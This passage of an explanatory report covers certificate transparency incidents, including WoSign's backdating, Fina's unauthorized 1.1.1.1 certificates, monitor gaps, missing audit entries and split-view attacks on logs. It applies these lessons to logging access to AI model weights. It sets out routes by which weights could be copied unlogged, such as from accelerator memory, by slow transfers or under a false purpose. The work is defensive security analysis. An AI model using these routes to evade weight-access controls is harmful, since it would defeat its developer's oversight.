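On 7 October WoSign admitted that it had backdated 64 certificates and had not been honest about buying StartCom, according to Computest's *The latest on StartCom and WoSign* (2016). The total matches the 62 certificates Mozilla had suspected plus two that StartCom had issued to Tyro. WoSign also announced that Wang, who had authorized the backdating, would lose his post. The PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, attributed the admission to the forensic evidence Mozilla had uncovered.

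### What the auditor missed

Mozilla held WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, responsible for two failures in particular. In 2015 Google had found that WoSign's certificates broke the baseline rules in several ways. For example, WoSign had put an advertisement in 15,211 free certificates, in a field meant for verified information about the holder. Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of these faults. WoSign revealed the second failure in September 2016, when it published a screenshot from one of its servers in an incident report. The screenshot showed software from December 2011, although the security rules covered by the audit gave CAs six months to install recommended patches.

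The auditor had reported some faults, including 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers, but WoSign had disclosed those itself. When mailing list participants asked why the audit had missed a flaw in how WoSign checked control of a website, Wang answered that it was "too technical" for most auditors. Mozilla accepted that a CA should tell its auditors about incidents and not leave them to find out, so the audit was least useful for detecting anything WoSign wanted to hide. Mozilla's published complaints about the auditor did not mention the backdating, which outsiders had worked out from public data.

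In *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, Wilson (2016) announced that Mozilla would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong. Markham added that the ban was permanent and worldwide but applied only to that branch, so it did not affect the Korean firm whose audit of CrossCert came into question three months later.

### Sanctions based on dates

Browser makers wanted to stop trusting new certificates from WoSign and StartCom without breaking websites that already used the two companies' certificates, so they needed a way to tell old certificates from new ones.

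Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) set 21 October as the date after which new certificates from the two companies would be distrusted. Apple (2016) had acted first, against the part of WoSign that issued free certificates, and later extended its sanctions to both companies, according to its *Lists of available trusted root certificates in macOS*. Whalley (2016), writing for Google in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, said that WoSign had broken the rules knowingly and intentionally, and that Chrome would stop trusting both CAs in stages.

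| Browser maker | Existing certificates it still accepted | Who supplied the date |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Start date no later than 21 October 2016 | The CA |
| Apple, first step | WoSign's free certificates, if in public logs by 19 September 2016 | Log operators |
| Apple, second step | Start date before 1 December 2016 | The CA |
| Google | Issued before 21 October 2016, and either compliant with Chrome's logging policy or for a known customer's domain | Partly log operators |

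Mozilla's rule relied on the issuance date written in each certificate, the same field WoSign had falsified. Either CA could have kept selling certificates that Firefox accepted by writing a September date on them. Mozilla openly acknowledged this and tried to deter it by warning that if anyone discovered further backdating, by any means, it would immediately and permanently stop trusting all the old certificates as well. When a participant asked how Mozilla would detect backdating, Markham joked that he could not give away all his secrets. The threat was serious because it put every existing customer at risk, but it could deter a CA only if the CA expected someone to notice the backdating.

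Mozilla could have listed the certificates or domains to exempt, but Wilson wrote that there were too many certificates and too little time. Apple's first rule relied on public logs instead. WoSign could put any start date on a certificate it signed in October, but it could not have entered that certificate in a public log in September. However, the rule would also reject honestly dated certificates that nobody had logged. This mattered more for StartCom. Peter Bowen, a participant in the discussion of Apple's announcement, said that as far as he knew, StartCom had not actively logged its certificates from 2015 or early 2016.

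Matt Palmer had proposed a stricter rule in August, in the thread Markham began. WoSign had promised to put SCTs in every certificate issued after 5 July 2016 and had invited browsers to reject any without them. Palmer replied that this gave no protection against a CA that could backdate its certificates. He wanted browsers to require SCTs for every WoSign certificate, whatever its start date, and to treat the earliest SCT as the date of issue.

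Palmer's rule works because a dated signature from an outside party proves that a record existed by that time. The signature does not show how much older the record is, as the Tyro certificate demonstrated. But if every certificate or weight-access log entry needs such a signature soon after its claimed date, nobody can write one later and pass it off as older. The signer must be independent and have an accurate clock. Wilson therefore required WoSign and StartCom, if they wanted to return, to put SCTs from at least two logs in every certificate, one run by Google and one run by neither Google nor the CA.

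## The 1.1.1.1 certificates that went unnoticed, 2024–2025

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the American infrastructure company that runs a service at that address. Outsiders had to work out when WoSign had really signed its certificates to expose it, but anyone could have found Fina's by searching the public logs for the address. Cloudflare runs public logs itself, yet nobody there noticed the certificates for more than 18 months.

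### Twelve certificates for one address

Cloudflare's DNS resolver, at 1.1.1.1, translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Most website certificates contain only names. But a device has to reach its resolver before it can look up any name, so the resolver's certificate has to contain the numerical address.

According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them. The other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months. All twelve also listed other names, such as test1.hr, most of which were unregistered.

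Fina told Cloudflare that its staff had typed the wrong IP address while testing the live issuing system. Perincic, writing for Fina in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, reported a thirteenth certificate, for Oracle's address 2.2.2.2. Fina's written rules had allowed internal test certificates since 2019. Its staff regularly checked a sample of issued certificates but excluded test certificates. Fina also issued certificates without first running the software check for errors that industry rules require.

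On 1 September 2025 someone posted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, about a possible unauthorized certificate. Over the next two days, two people reported the problem through Cloudflare's channel for security researchers, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports. They acted on a third report, sent to a public mailing list on 3 September, and declared an incident about an hour later. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

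In *Incident Report*, Youfu Zhang (2025) told Mozilla's mailing list on 3 September about three certificates for 1.1.1.1 that were still valid. By the next day, other participants had pointed out a certificate for Oracle's address. One of them ran a single search of Fina's certificates and found seven more with invalid entries, including private network addresses and names with spaces in them.

### What an attacker would have needed

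To impersonate Cloudflare's resolver, an attacker would have needed one of the certificates, the matching private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept traffic between that device and 1.1.1.1. The attacker could then have seen which sites the victim looked up and sent back false addresses.

Fina said that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, much as Symantec had said in 2015. Cloudflare had no way to verify this, but it found no evidence of an attack. Its engineers checked historical routing records and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1, though this check would not have revealed an interceptor already on the path between a user and Cloudflare. About 60% of the resolver's queries arrive unencrypted, and an interceptor could read or change those without a certificate.

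Microsoft and a trust service provider in the European Union trusted Fina by default. Google, Apple and Mozilla did not, so Chrome, Safari and Firefox users were safe under default settings.

This also meant that Fina had less reason to log its certificates. Most DNS software, unlike those browsers, doesn't check for SCTs. Jeremy Rowley wrote in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025) that Microsoft had almost required logging but changed its policy before it took effect. Fina told iTnews, in *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, that it had logged the test certificates as part of its standard procedure. Cloudflare reasonably called the detection lucky, since Fina had left 33 valid certificates of another type unlogged.

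### Three failures at Cloudflare

Cloudflare also runs a monitor that emails customers about new certificates for their domains, so its engineers understood the system as well as almost anyone. They admitted three failures. First, the monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Second, even if it had, Cloudflare lacked the filters to pick out suspicious certificates, and it manages too many names to review every new certificate by hand. Third, the alerts were so noisy that the company had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

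The first failure was a gap in the software, and the other two came from the number of alerts. Someone looking only at certificates for 1.1.1.1 would probably have spotted Fina's at once, because Cloudflare's own certificate for that address in 2025 came from DigiCert. Administrators of the Tor anonymity network describe the same difficulty in the Tor Project's *monitor certificate transparency logs*. They called it "a surprisingly hard problem" to get an alert for any false certificate but not for the certificates they regularly ordered themselves.

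An actual attack went unnoticed in a similar way in 2023, when someone intercepted encrypted traffic to the Russian messaging service jabber.ru for up to six months. The Record reported that the service's administrator discovered the interception only after receiving a notice that a certificate had expired. That certificate was one of several that the attacker had obtained from the CA Let's Encrypt, according to *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*. These were in the public logs too, according to a participant in the forum thread *Is Let's Encrypt really secure?*, so the administrator could have found them months earlier.

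### What monitors miss

Few domain owners can read the logs themselves. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) calculated that in 2018 an owner would have had to download about 28 gigabytes a day, even from the smallest adequate set of logs. Most owners therefore rely on someone else's monitor, and two studies have found that such monitors often return incomplete results.

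Li and colleagues searched five monitors for certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular websites. They had no complete list for comparison, so they combined the monitors' results and counted the certificates missing from each. This method could not detect certificates that all five missed, so the true gaps may have been larger.

In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to test six monitors every day for 52 days in early 2020, covering 3,996 domains and about 964,000 certificates. They counted a certificate as missed if a monitor failed to return it on any day when it should have, so certificates that turned up late also count as missed. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows the share that a monitor never returned.

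| Monitor | Missing, 2018 | Missing at least once, 2020 | Never returned, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| Entrust | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The last column matters most to an owner who checks regularly, and crt.sh and SSLMate did well on it. Most of SSLMate's misses in 2020 came from internal errors that it reported to the user. Delays still matter, because an attacker can use a false certificate until someone finds it. Google and SSLMate returned almost all of their late certificates within two days, but Censys took up to 15. The monitors also did better on small sites. In the 2018 study, all five found the certificate of every popular site that had only one.

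Many of the reasons monitors missed certificates were mundane. Entrust's monitor read only the logs that Google operated and returned at most 5,000 results for a domain. Its search was also case-sensitive, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate by requesting it for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". Facebook's monitor lost certificates when it split long results into pages. Some monitors could also have missed certificates like Fina's. Li and colleagues found that in 2018 three of the five monitors searched only the name fields, so a search for 1.1.1.1 on those three would have missed a certificate that listed the address only in the IP address field.

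These figures are old and shouldn't be read as current error rates. Google has since suspended its search service, and Facebook fixed the paging fault after the researchers reported it. The studies also tested searches, not email alerts like Cloudflare's. But Sun and colleagues point out that nothing in Certificate Transparency obliges anyone to inspect the monitors, and they propose "watchers" that would compare several monitors' answers and investigate the differences. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) had earlier described an extension to the standard's unadopted second version that would let owners verify that a monitor's notifications were correct.

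### Filtering out the expected certificates

In 2026 Cloudflare changed its alerts to cut down on unneeded emails. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, write that the service is now on for more than 650,000 customer domains and that most of the unneeded alerts were about certificates Cloudflare itself had obtained for its customers. Cloudflare can renew each certificate up to six times a year, and every renewal used to trigger an email. One customer, who said "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end," turned the alerts off on all their sites.

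Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered, but its ordering and alert systems were separate, so the engineers needed an identifier that both could use. The alert system already computed a fingerprint for each certificate, but the ordering system could compute it only once it had the final certificate. By then, the precertificate might already have appeared in a log and triggered an alert.

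They chose the certificate's public key instead. Cloudflare generates a new key pair for every order, and the ordering system now stores a hash of the public key before it contacts the CA. The same key appears in the precertificate and the final certificate. When the alert system finds a new log entry, it hashes the key in that entry and checks the hash against the stored ones. It emails the customer only if there is no match.

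An outsider can't easily exploit this filter. A false certificate is useful only to someone who holds its private key, and only Cloudflare holds the private keys for the orders it has recorded. A certificate with Fina's own key would not match those orders, so it would trigger an alert if the monitor covered IP addresses.

Cloudflare's customer guide, *Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, says that alerts are off by default, so customers have to turn them on. Certificates that a customer obtained elsewhere also trigger alerts, and the guide tells customers to check whether their organization, or a service it uses, requested the certificate. The guide also says that the monitor does not catch lookalike domains such as cloudf1are.com.

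### Knowing which accesses are legitimate

Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used a formal model to test when Certificate Transparency can identify who is responsible for a false certificate. The domain owner in the model must give the monitor the "ground truth", meaning the correct details of its certificates. If the monitor and the logs are honest, the evidence then identifies the CA at fault, but only for certificates that someone checks. The model also allows for a monitor that receives a false certificate and does nothing, which Treitz calls sleeping.

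A log therefore lets people detect wrongdoing if they know what should be in it and check it. Google's engineers did this in 2015 and caught Symantec within days. Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered for 1.1.1.1 but didn't check the logs for others.

For model weights, the equivalent knowledge is a list of approved jobs and people. A log entry for the copying of a model to a certain server at 02:14 on a Sunday does not show whether the copy was a backup or a theft. If the developer had already recorded that a backup job was allowed to copy that model to that server on Sunday nights, software could match the two records and raise no alert. A copy to any other server would raise one. Without such a list, a reader of the log would have to ask about every entry and would probably stop reading them, as the customer did with the emails.

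Cloudflare's solution suggests how to link the two records. A developer could create a new signing key for each approved job, store a hash of the public key with the approval, and require the job to sign every request for weights. A job's name would be a poor identifier, because an intruder could put an approved name on a different request. The matching software should also raise an alert for any entry it cannot interpret, to avoid repeating Cloudflare's mistake with IP addresses. To find out whether anyone reads the alerts, the developer could occasionally make a harmless copy without approval and time the response.

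The list of approvals then needs as much protection as the log. An insider who could add an approval before stealing the weights, or backdate one afterwards, could make the theft look authorized. The developer should record approvals in an append-only log too, before the access they cover. Approvals also have to be narrow, because one that lets all research staff read any model at any time would match almost everything. Even with a narrow approval, an engineer allowed to load a model on a test machine could copy it from there, and the original access would still match the list.

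An outside reader of a weight-access log, such as a regulator, would also have to get the list of expected entries from the developer it was checking, whereas a domain owner already knows which certificates to expect.

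## Events that never reach the log

Comparing accesses with a list of approvals helps only if the accesses are in the log. In mid-2026, a CA named Certainly found that entries were missing from its audit log, the internal record that CAs must keep of how they approve and issue certificates. This record is separate from the public logs. Certainly's *Missing audit log entries for certificates issued during capacity testing* (2026) reports that on 1 and 2 April the company tested how fast it could issue certificates. At 280 to 360 certificates a second, the test filled up syslog, the standard channel through which programs send messages to logging software. As a result, 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their audit entries.

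The direct harm was small because the test software had requested all but one of these certificates, and all of them had expired by the time Certainly reported the problem. But Certainly noticed the gap only during its annual audit. It promised a full report by 13 July.

GitLab, a service that stores and manages source code, had a larger loss that May. For about three hours, while a job queue was near capacity, it dropped every audit record it should have streamed to customers (Jarvis, 2026, *Incident Review*).

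Nobody at Certainly had changed or deleted an audit log entry, so if the company had kept the log in a Merkle tree, every consistency proof would have passed.

### What a consistency proof leaves out

Let A = (a1, …, am) be the entries that an old checkpoint covers, and B = (b1, …, bn) the entries that a newer one covers. A consistency proof establishes that

m ≤ n, and ai = bi for every i from 1 to m.

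In other words, A is a prefix of B. This property is called integrity. Completeness involves a third collection, E, which contains every event that took place before the new checkpoint and should have been recorded. The log is complete if everything in E is also in B. A consistency proof can't establish this because the operator computes the proof entirely from the entries in B.

Suppose engineers access a model four times, in the order w, x, y, z, and the logging software drops y. The old checkpoint covers (w, x) and the new one covers (w, x, z). The log would have the same entries, hashes and proofs if y had never happened, so no test that uses only the log can reveal the omission. A witness would co-sign the new checkpoint whether or not y happened.

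Someone who learns of an unlogged event from another source can ask the operator for an inclusion proof, which the operator can't produce. The operator could still add the event after a later one, because an append-only log accepts late entries, but its position would show that it was late. The log's completeness therefore always depends on information or pressure from outside the log.

### Browsers that refuse unlogged certificates

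Browsers enforce logging in Certificate Transparency by rejecting certificates without signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). *SoK* (2023), a survey of systems built on public logs, points out that a malicious CA therefore can't defeat the system by withholding its certificates. In July 2018, Chrome began refusing unlogged certificates issued after 30 April of that year, according to an archived US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018). An SCT is a log operator's promise to add the certificate, and some operators have not kept that promise.

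Refusal also exposes honest mistakes quickly. In *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, Ayer (2025) found 16 CAs issuing new certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected. Most of these CAs had relied on new logs that not all browser makers yet listed as usable. Cybertrust Japan had left a field blank when copying SCTs into its certificates, which made the signatures invalid. Visitors to the affected websites saw an error page, and one of Ayer's readers learned about it from a relative whose business site had stopped working properly in Safari.

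Certainly's missing entries had no such effect. The certificates worked without them, so no customer had any reason to complain.

### Software that accepts unlogged certificates

Much of the internet's software doesn't check for SCTs. *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* (Ristic, 2026) reports that modern browsers, Apple's networking libraries and, more recently, Android's require logging, but almost everything else ignores it. This includes many programming languages' networking libraries and the connections between mail servers. Some apps check SCTs against old lists of logs that Google has frozen. Google warns that these apps get none of Certificate Transparency's guarantees, because anyone can make a certificate pass their checks without logging it.

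A case from October 2026 shows how much depends on the software that receives the certificate. Someone using the name Wayne showed browser makers that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to the Indian CA eMudhra were compromised. A CA uses such keys to sign websites' certificates, so anyone holding them could impersonate any site. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), eMudhra had generated the keys incorrectly, and anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates since April 2025. Arghire (2026) reported in *Browsers Block eMudhra Intermediate CAs Over Recoverable Private Keys* that root programs were blocking the certificates.

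The public logs contained no certificates from these eight issuers for the 18 months in question. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* concludes from this that nobody could have attacked browsers that require logging. That seems right for up-to-date browsers such as Chrome, provided the log operators were honest. The empty logs don't show whether other software was attacked, because an attacker had no need to log a certificate meant for a mail server, for example.

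Google's logging requirement of June 2026 narrows this gap because it also covers certificates that are not meant for browsers. Logging to one recognized log is enough to meet the requirement. Chrome's policy recommends but does not require logging the final certificate as well as the precertificate, although DigiCert (2026) told its customers that Google required both.

The logging requirement would not have covered Fina, because Chrome did not trust it, and it does not cover private CAs, which organizations run for their own internal systems. DigiCert recommends private certificates to customers who used to keep domain names out of the logs for branding, privacy or security reasons. The requirement also has no effect on someone who has a CA's key without permission, as an attacker could have had at eMudhra. That person will not log a false certificate unless the victim's software rejects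 unlogged ones.

Ristic notes that the industry's baseline rules still don't require logging. Google plans to start using a new kind of certificate in 2027 that would merge logging with issuance, according to Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). A CA could then no longer issue one of these certificates without logging it.

### Apple's servers

Apple has applied the same kind of refusal to software. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers must decrypt a request to answer it, so users need assurance about what the servers do with the data.

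Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design. Apple records a measurement, in effect a hash, of every version of the server software in a public append-only log. Each server provides an attestation, a statement of which software it is running, signed with a key in its security chip. The user's device checks the attestation against the log and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is listed. If Apple's staff installed an unlisted version on a server, users' devices would not send it anything it could decrypt.

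This check runs on the user's device, in software that Apple also writes. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company has published the source code of the component that enforces the check, along with tools for verifying the log's consistency, so that outsiders can examine the check. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on the servers.

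Apple's log records software versions, not individual requests. Researchers can use it to see which programs could have handled a user's data, but they still have to examine those programs for flaws.

### A key that the developer cannot use without logging

A frontier AI developer owns the weights and usually controls the machines that read them, so there is no counterpart to the browser. The developer would have to build the refusal into its own systems. It could store the weights encrypted and give the decryption key to a separate key service, which would handle each request as follows:

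1. A job asks for the key to a particular model and signs the request.
2. The key service submits an entry naming the job, the model, the destination server and the time.
3. The log operator returns an inclusion proof and a checkpoint that outside witnesses have co-signed.
4. The key service verifies both and releases the key in a form that only the named server can decrypt.

Anyone who copied the stored file without following these steps would have only encrypted data. For this to work, the key must not exist anywhere else, even as a spare copy in an administrator's safe, and the key service must run software that its administrators can't secretly replace with a version that skips the logging. Attestation of the kind Apple uses would help meet the software requirement.

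An event can go unlogged if software acts on it before logging it. Google Trust Services' *Missing authorization audit log entry for certificate issuance* (2025) describes how Google's CA issued a certificate with no audit log entry for the domain's approval. The software marked the domain as approved in a database before writing the approval to the log, and on 22 July 2025 a request timed out between the two steps. The flaw had been in the code since March 2020. The engineers reversed the steps, so the software now writes the log entry before it updates the database, and it cannot issue a certificate until the database has been updated.

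The original system did not issue certificates without a log entry. The CA later began checking domains from six network locations and added a log entry summarizing the results, but the software did not wait for this entry before issuing. A developer could make the same mistake when adding a new way to load a model.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for the log slows a prototype that records decisions about AI requests. When the prototype responded before the record was safely on disk, it handled about 27,000 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for the disk, it handled about 240 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Waiting for the disk would probably be acceptable for a key service, because loading a large model takes far longer than 16 milliseconds and 240 releases a second is about 20 million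 a day. Waiting for outside witnesses would add to the delay.

A system that waits for its log slows down or rejects requests when it is overloaded, rather than losing entries. Tuscolo2026h2, a public certificate log, did this in August 2026. Valsorda (2026) reports in *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* that for 30 minutes the log rejected most submissions and took up to 80 seconds to answer, but still added every accepted submission on time.

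Beshane's prototype halts if it can't write a record, so a developer that copied this rule could not load its models during a log outage. Security rules often allow other responses. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur*, a catalogue of such rules, includes one under which intrusion detection systems keep running when storage is full and overwrite their oldest records. Under another, they queue records locally when they lose contact with the central logging server. Overwriting would defeat the purpose of an append-only log, and an intruder who controlled the machine could delete a local queue before it reached the log.

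### Accesses that escape the key service

Even a key service that works perfectly logs only the release of the key. After that, the weights are unencrypted in the memory of the accelerators, the specialized chips that run the model. An administrator who controls the server could copy them from there, and the log would contain only the entry for an ordinary load. If the server kept the key, it could also decrypt the file again without creating a new log entry.

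Apple treats administrator access to live servers as a serious risk to users' data. It warns that an administrator backing up a server during an outage could accidentally copy sensitive data, and that criminals try to steal administrators' credentials to get such data. Private Cloud Compute servers therefore have no remote shell, the usual tool for giving commands to a distant machine. Apple also assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data during processing. A developer could remove remote shells from the servers that run finished models, but researchers still training and debugging a model would find this much harder to accept. Training also creates new weights directly in memory, so the first unencrypted copy exists before there is any key to release.

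Copies that already exist outside the system are another gap. They might include an old backup, a copy at a cloud provider, or a file that an engineer saved before the log began. None of these needs the key service, so a thief could run one for years without creating an entry. The developer can search for and delete old copies, but it can't prove to an outsider that it found them all.

A person with permission to load a model can also lie about the reason. If an engineer requests the weights for a safety evaluation and then copies them to a private server, the log will contain an unaltered entry that states a false purpose. Beshane notes a related limit of the prototype, which records the model name, user identity and time that a caller supplies without checking them. A key service could fill in some of these fields itself, using its own clock, a hash of the model file and the server's attestation,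 but it has no comparable way to verify the purpose.

### Looking for missing entries

Several partial remedies can reveal that something is missing, and each works against a different kind of failure.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Entries lost between the source and the log | Events that the source never numbered |
| Heartbeats | Logging that has stopped completely | Scattered losses while heartbeats still arrive |
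| Loss counters and queue alarms | Overload | Deliberate omission |
| Independent storage or network counts | Unlogged reads and large unexplained transfers | Slow copying, or a disk that someone carries out |

The key service can give each event a sequence number before sending it. If the log contains events 41, 42 and 44, anyone who can read the entries knows that 43 is missing. Beshane's prototype checks for such gaps when it restarts and refuses to open a record that has one. If Certainly's issuing software had numbered its audit entries before passing them to syslog, a simple program could probably have found the losses the same day.

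If the last entries in a sequence are lost, no gap appears until another event arrives. To reveal such a loss sooner, the key service can send a heartbeat entry with the latest sequence number, for example every minute, even if nobody has asked for a key. A missing heartbeat means that logging has stopped or someone has cut the connection. The regular checkpoints of public certificate logs serve a similar purpose. During the Tuscolo overload, one to three of the intervals between checkpoints exceeded 60 seconds, which an outsider could have seen without access to the operator's systems.

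Ordinary logging software already has tools for detecting overload. Broadcom's *CB Response* (2019) describes a common syslog program that drops messages when they arrive too fast but records how many it has lost. NetApp's *audit log events* lists a warning that the company's storage systems send when the queue of audit messages is 75% full, so administrators can act before losing any. These tools are cheap and would work for failures like Certainly's, but a dishonest administrator could switch them off.

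Comparing the log with an independent record is the most useful of these remedies against an insider. Google Trust Services found its missing entry this way, when a program that compares two sets of records flagged a mismatch three days after the certificate was issued. The engineers then cut the delay to about 24 hours. They decided against cutting it much further because entries can take time to travel between systems, and an earlier comparison would report many late entries as missing.

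For weights, the second record could come from the storage system. Suppose a model's file is one terabyte and the log contains three loads for one day. If the storage system counted five terabytes read from that file, someone has to explain the other two. A failed load that restarted halfway could account for part of the difference, so a mismatch justifies an investigation but doesn't prove theft.

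Network counts can also expose some accesses that the key service can't. If an engineer loads a model for an evaluation and a terabyte then leaves the server, the transfer doesn't fit the stated purpose, whether the data came from the disk or from accelerator memory. A thief could instead send ten gigabytes a day and finish in about three months. The developer would need to keep the server's normal outbound traffic low for anyone to notice transfers of that size.

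The counts are little use if the person who can suppress a log entry can also change them. Different staff should run the counters on separate equipment and add the totals to the append-only log every hour or so, before anyone knows which figures will matter. To spot a missing entry, an outside reader would need these totals as well as the access entries. Google Trust Services noted that no third party could have found its missing entry, because finding it required comparing records that only the CA held.

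## Logs that show different histories to different people

An operator can also hide an entry by putting it in a version of the log that only the victim sees. This is a split view, which Google tests for before adding a log to Chrome's list. Each version can be a correctly built Merkle tree, so inclusion and consistency proofs work in both.

### Two trees of 1,024 entries

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries, and the monitors and a victim's browser both hold the checkpoint for that size. The browser, unlike any in use today, asks for proofs. The log operator is working with a dishonest CA that has issued a false certificate for a bank. The operator extends the log into two trees of 1,024 entries that differ only at entry 1,001, which is an ordinary certificate for a bakery in the monitors' tree and the false certificate in the victim's. The operator signs a checkpoint for each tree, with top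 hash M for the monitors and V for the victim.

Both sides ask for proof that the log has only grown. A consistency proof from 1,000 entries to 1,024 contains eight hashes. Six cover the old entries, one covers entries 1,001 to 1,008, and one covers entries 1,009 to 1,024. The two sides' proofs differ only in the hash for entries 1,001 to 1,008. Both proofs pass because both trees extend the old one.

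The browser then asks for an inclusion proof for the bank's certificate. The operator sends ten hashes, which depend on the other 1,023 entries but not on entry 1,001, so they are the same in both trees. They give V when combined with the false certificate and M when combined with the bakery's, so they also prove to the monitors that the bakery's certificate is in their tree.

The operator would have to break the hash function to hide a rewritten entry, but it hasn't had to here, because nobody who holds V asks the operator to prove that V is consistent with M. Treitz points out that each party can verify only that the log is consistent with what that party saw earlier.

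If the browser and a monitor compare checkpoints, they find that the same operator signed two different top hashes for a log of size 1,024, which proves misconduct. If the monitor has moved on to a checkpoint for 1,100 entries, the two must ask the operator for a consistency proof between their checkpoints. The operator cannot produce one, but this failure is weaker evidence because the operator can blame an outage.

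The operator also has to keep up the deception, because every later checkpoint the browser receives must extend V. A single checkpoint from the monitors' tree would make the next consistency proof fail.

Real browsers don't fetch checkpoints, so it is easier for an attacker to have dishonest log operators sign SCTs for the false certificate and leave it out of every tree. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) calls this an omission attack. Making browsers demand inclusion proofs would stop it, but operators could then satisfy a browser with a tree built just for that browser, so a complete defence has to deal with both attacks.

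### Gossip

The 2013 standard left the comparison to browsers and other clients, which were to "gossip" by exchanging checkpoints. It said that "the exact mechanism for gossip will be described in a separate document" (quoted in Educated Guesswork). A later draft by Laurie correctly states that comparing top hashes and consistency proofs efficiently detects a log that shows different things to different people, but someone first has to bring the checkpoints together.

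The separate document was a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2015), in *Gossiping in CT*, proposed three methods, two of which used websites as go-betweens:

- **SCT Feedback.** A browser returns SCTs to the website that supplied them, and the website passes them to auditors. If an attacker has impersonated the site, the browser eventually reaches the real one and hands over the evidence.
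- **STH Pollination.** A browser leaves checkpoints with the websites it visits and picks up checkpoints that other visitors left.
- **Trusted Auditor Relationship.** A browser deals directly with an auditor that its user trusts.

Returning an SCT to the website it came from can compromise a user's privacy, even though the site already knows about the original visit. The IETF's *AD Review* describes a user who gets an SCT at one location and then opens the browser at another. If the browser sends the SCT back without the user visiting the site, the site can link the two locations. The reviewer wanted browsers to send SCTs only during ordinary visits.

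Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, was the IETF area director responsible for the 2017 draft by Nordberg and colleagues. He later concluded that gossip between browsers doesn't work. Browsers have no obvious way to find and contact each other, and the IETF's solution was complicated. Even a browser that had a checkpoint might need to ask the log for a proof connecting its checkpoint to the one a website used, which would create another privacy problem. Nordberg and colleagues published their last draft in January 2018, and the IETF let it expire. As far as Rescorla knows, no browser implemented gossip. His objection doesn't apply to monitors, which can easily exchange checkpoints.

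Chrome's engineers tried to avoid gossip altogether. In a design by rsleevi and eranm (2015), Google would distribute verified checkpoints with Chrome's updates, and Chrome would fetch inclusion proofs through the user's DNS resolver, which already learns which sites the user looks up. Andrew Ayer writes on his site, agwa.name (2018), that relying on Google for checkpoints arguably doesn't make users less secure, since they already trust Google for the browser. Chrome seems to have dropped the plan.

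Exchanging checkpoints alone would not have detected the omission attack, because comparing checkpoints can't expose a certificate that is missing from every version of the tree. SCT Feedback could have exposed one, since it gave auditors the SCTs to check against the log. In Treitz's formal model, auditing SCTs can remove the need to assume that logs are honest, but exchanging checkpoints can't.

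### Rescorla's argument and Chrome's reply

Rescorla argued in 2023 that SCTs had replaced public verification with trust in the logs. In the system he had in mind, CAs publish every certificate, domain owners check what CAs have published, and browsers refuse anything unpublished. With SCTs, browsers instead accept a log operator's promise to publish the certificate. Requiring inclusion proofs for older certificates would not solve this, because a dishonest CA working with two dishonest log operators can always date a false certificate so that it looks too new to be in a tree.

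He concluded that Certificate Transparency had "more or less given up on public verifiability", leaving a countersignature scheme, in which a second party signs a document to confirm that it has seen it. Log operators could countersign certificates and publish them on ordinary websites, without Merkle trees or the strict deadlines that make logs hard to run.

Emily Stark of the Chrome team and Ryan Hurst, formerly of Google, challenged this on X. Stark pointed out that Chrome already audited some SCTs, a fact Rescorla had missed. Hurst argued that Chrome's rules for logs had more to do with the health of the whole system than with having to trust the logs, and that auditing had allowed Chrome to relax them. On 25 December Rescorla revised the post to say that the system offers "fairly limited public verifiability". He still maintained that a browser could accept an unlogged certificate and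 that finding it afterwards depended on Google.

The revised verdict is fair for browsers, but Rescorla undervalues how useful the trees are to monitors. If an operator quietly deleted an ordinary website's certificate from the log, a monitor that noticed could prove the deletion to others using signed checkpoints and the entries behind them. Without the trees, its only evidence would be its own copy.

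### How Chrome samples SCTs

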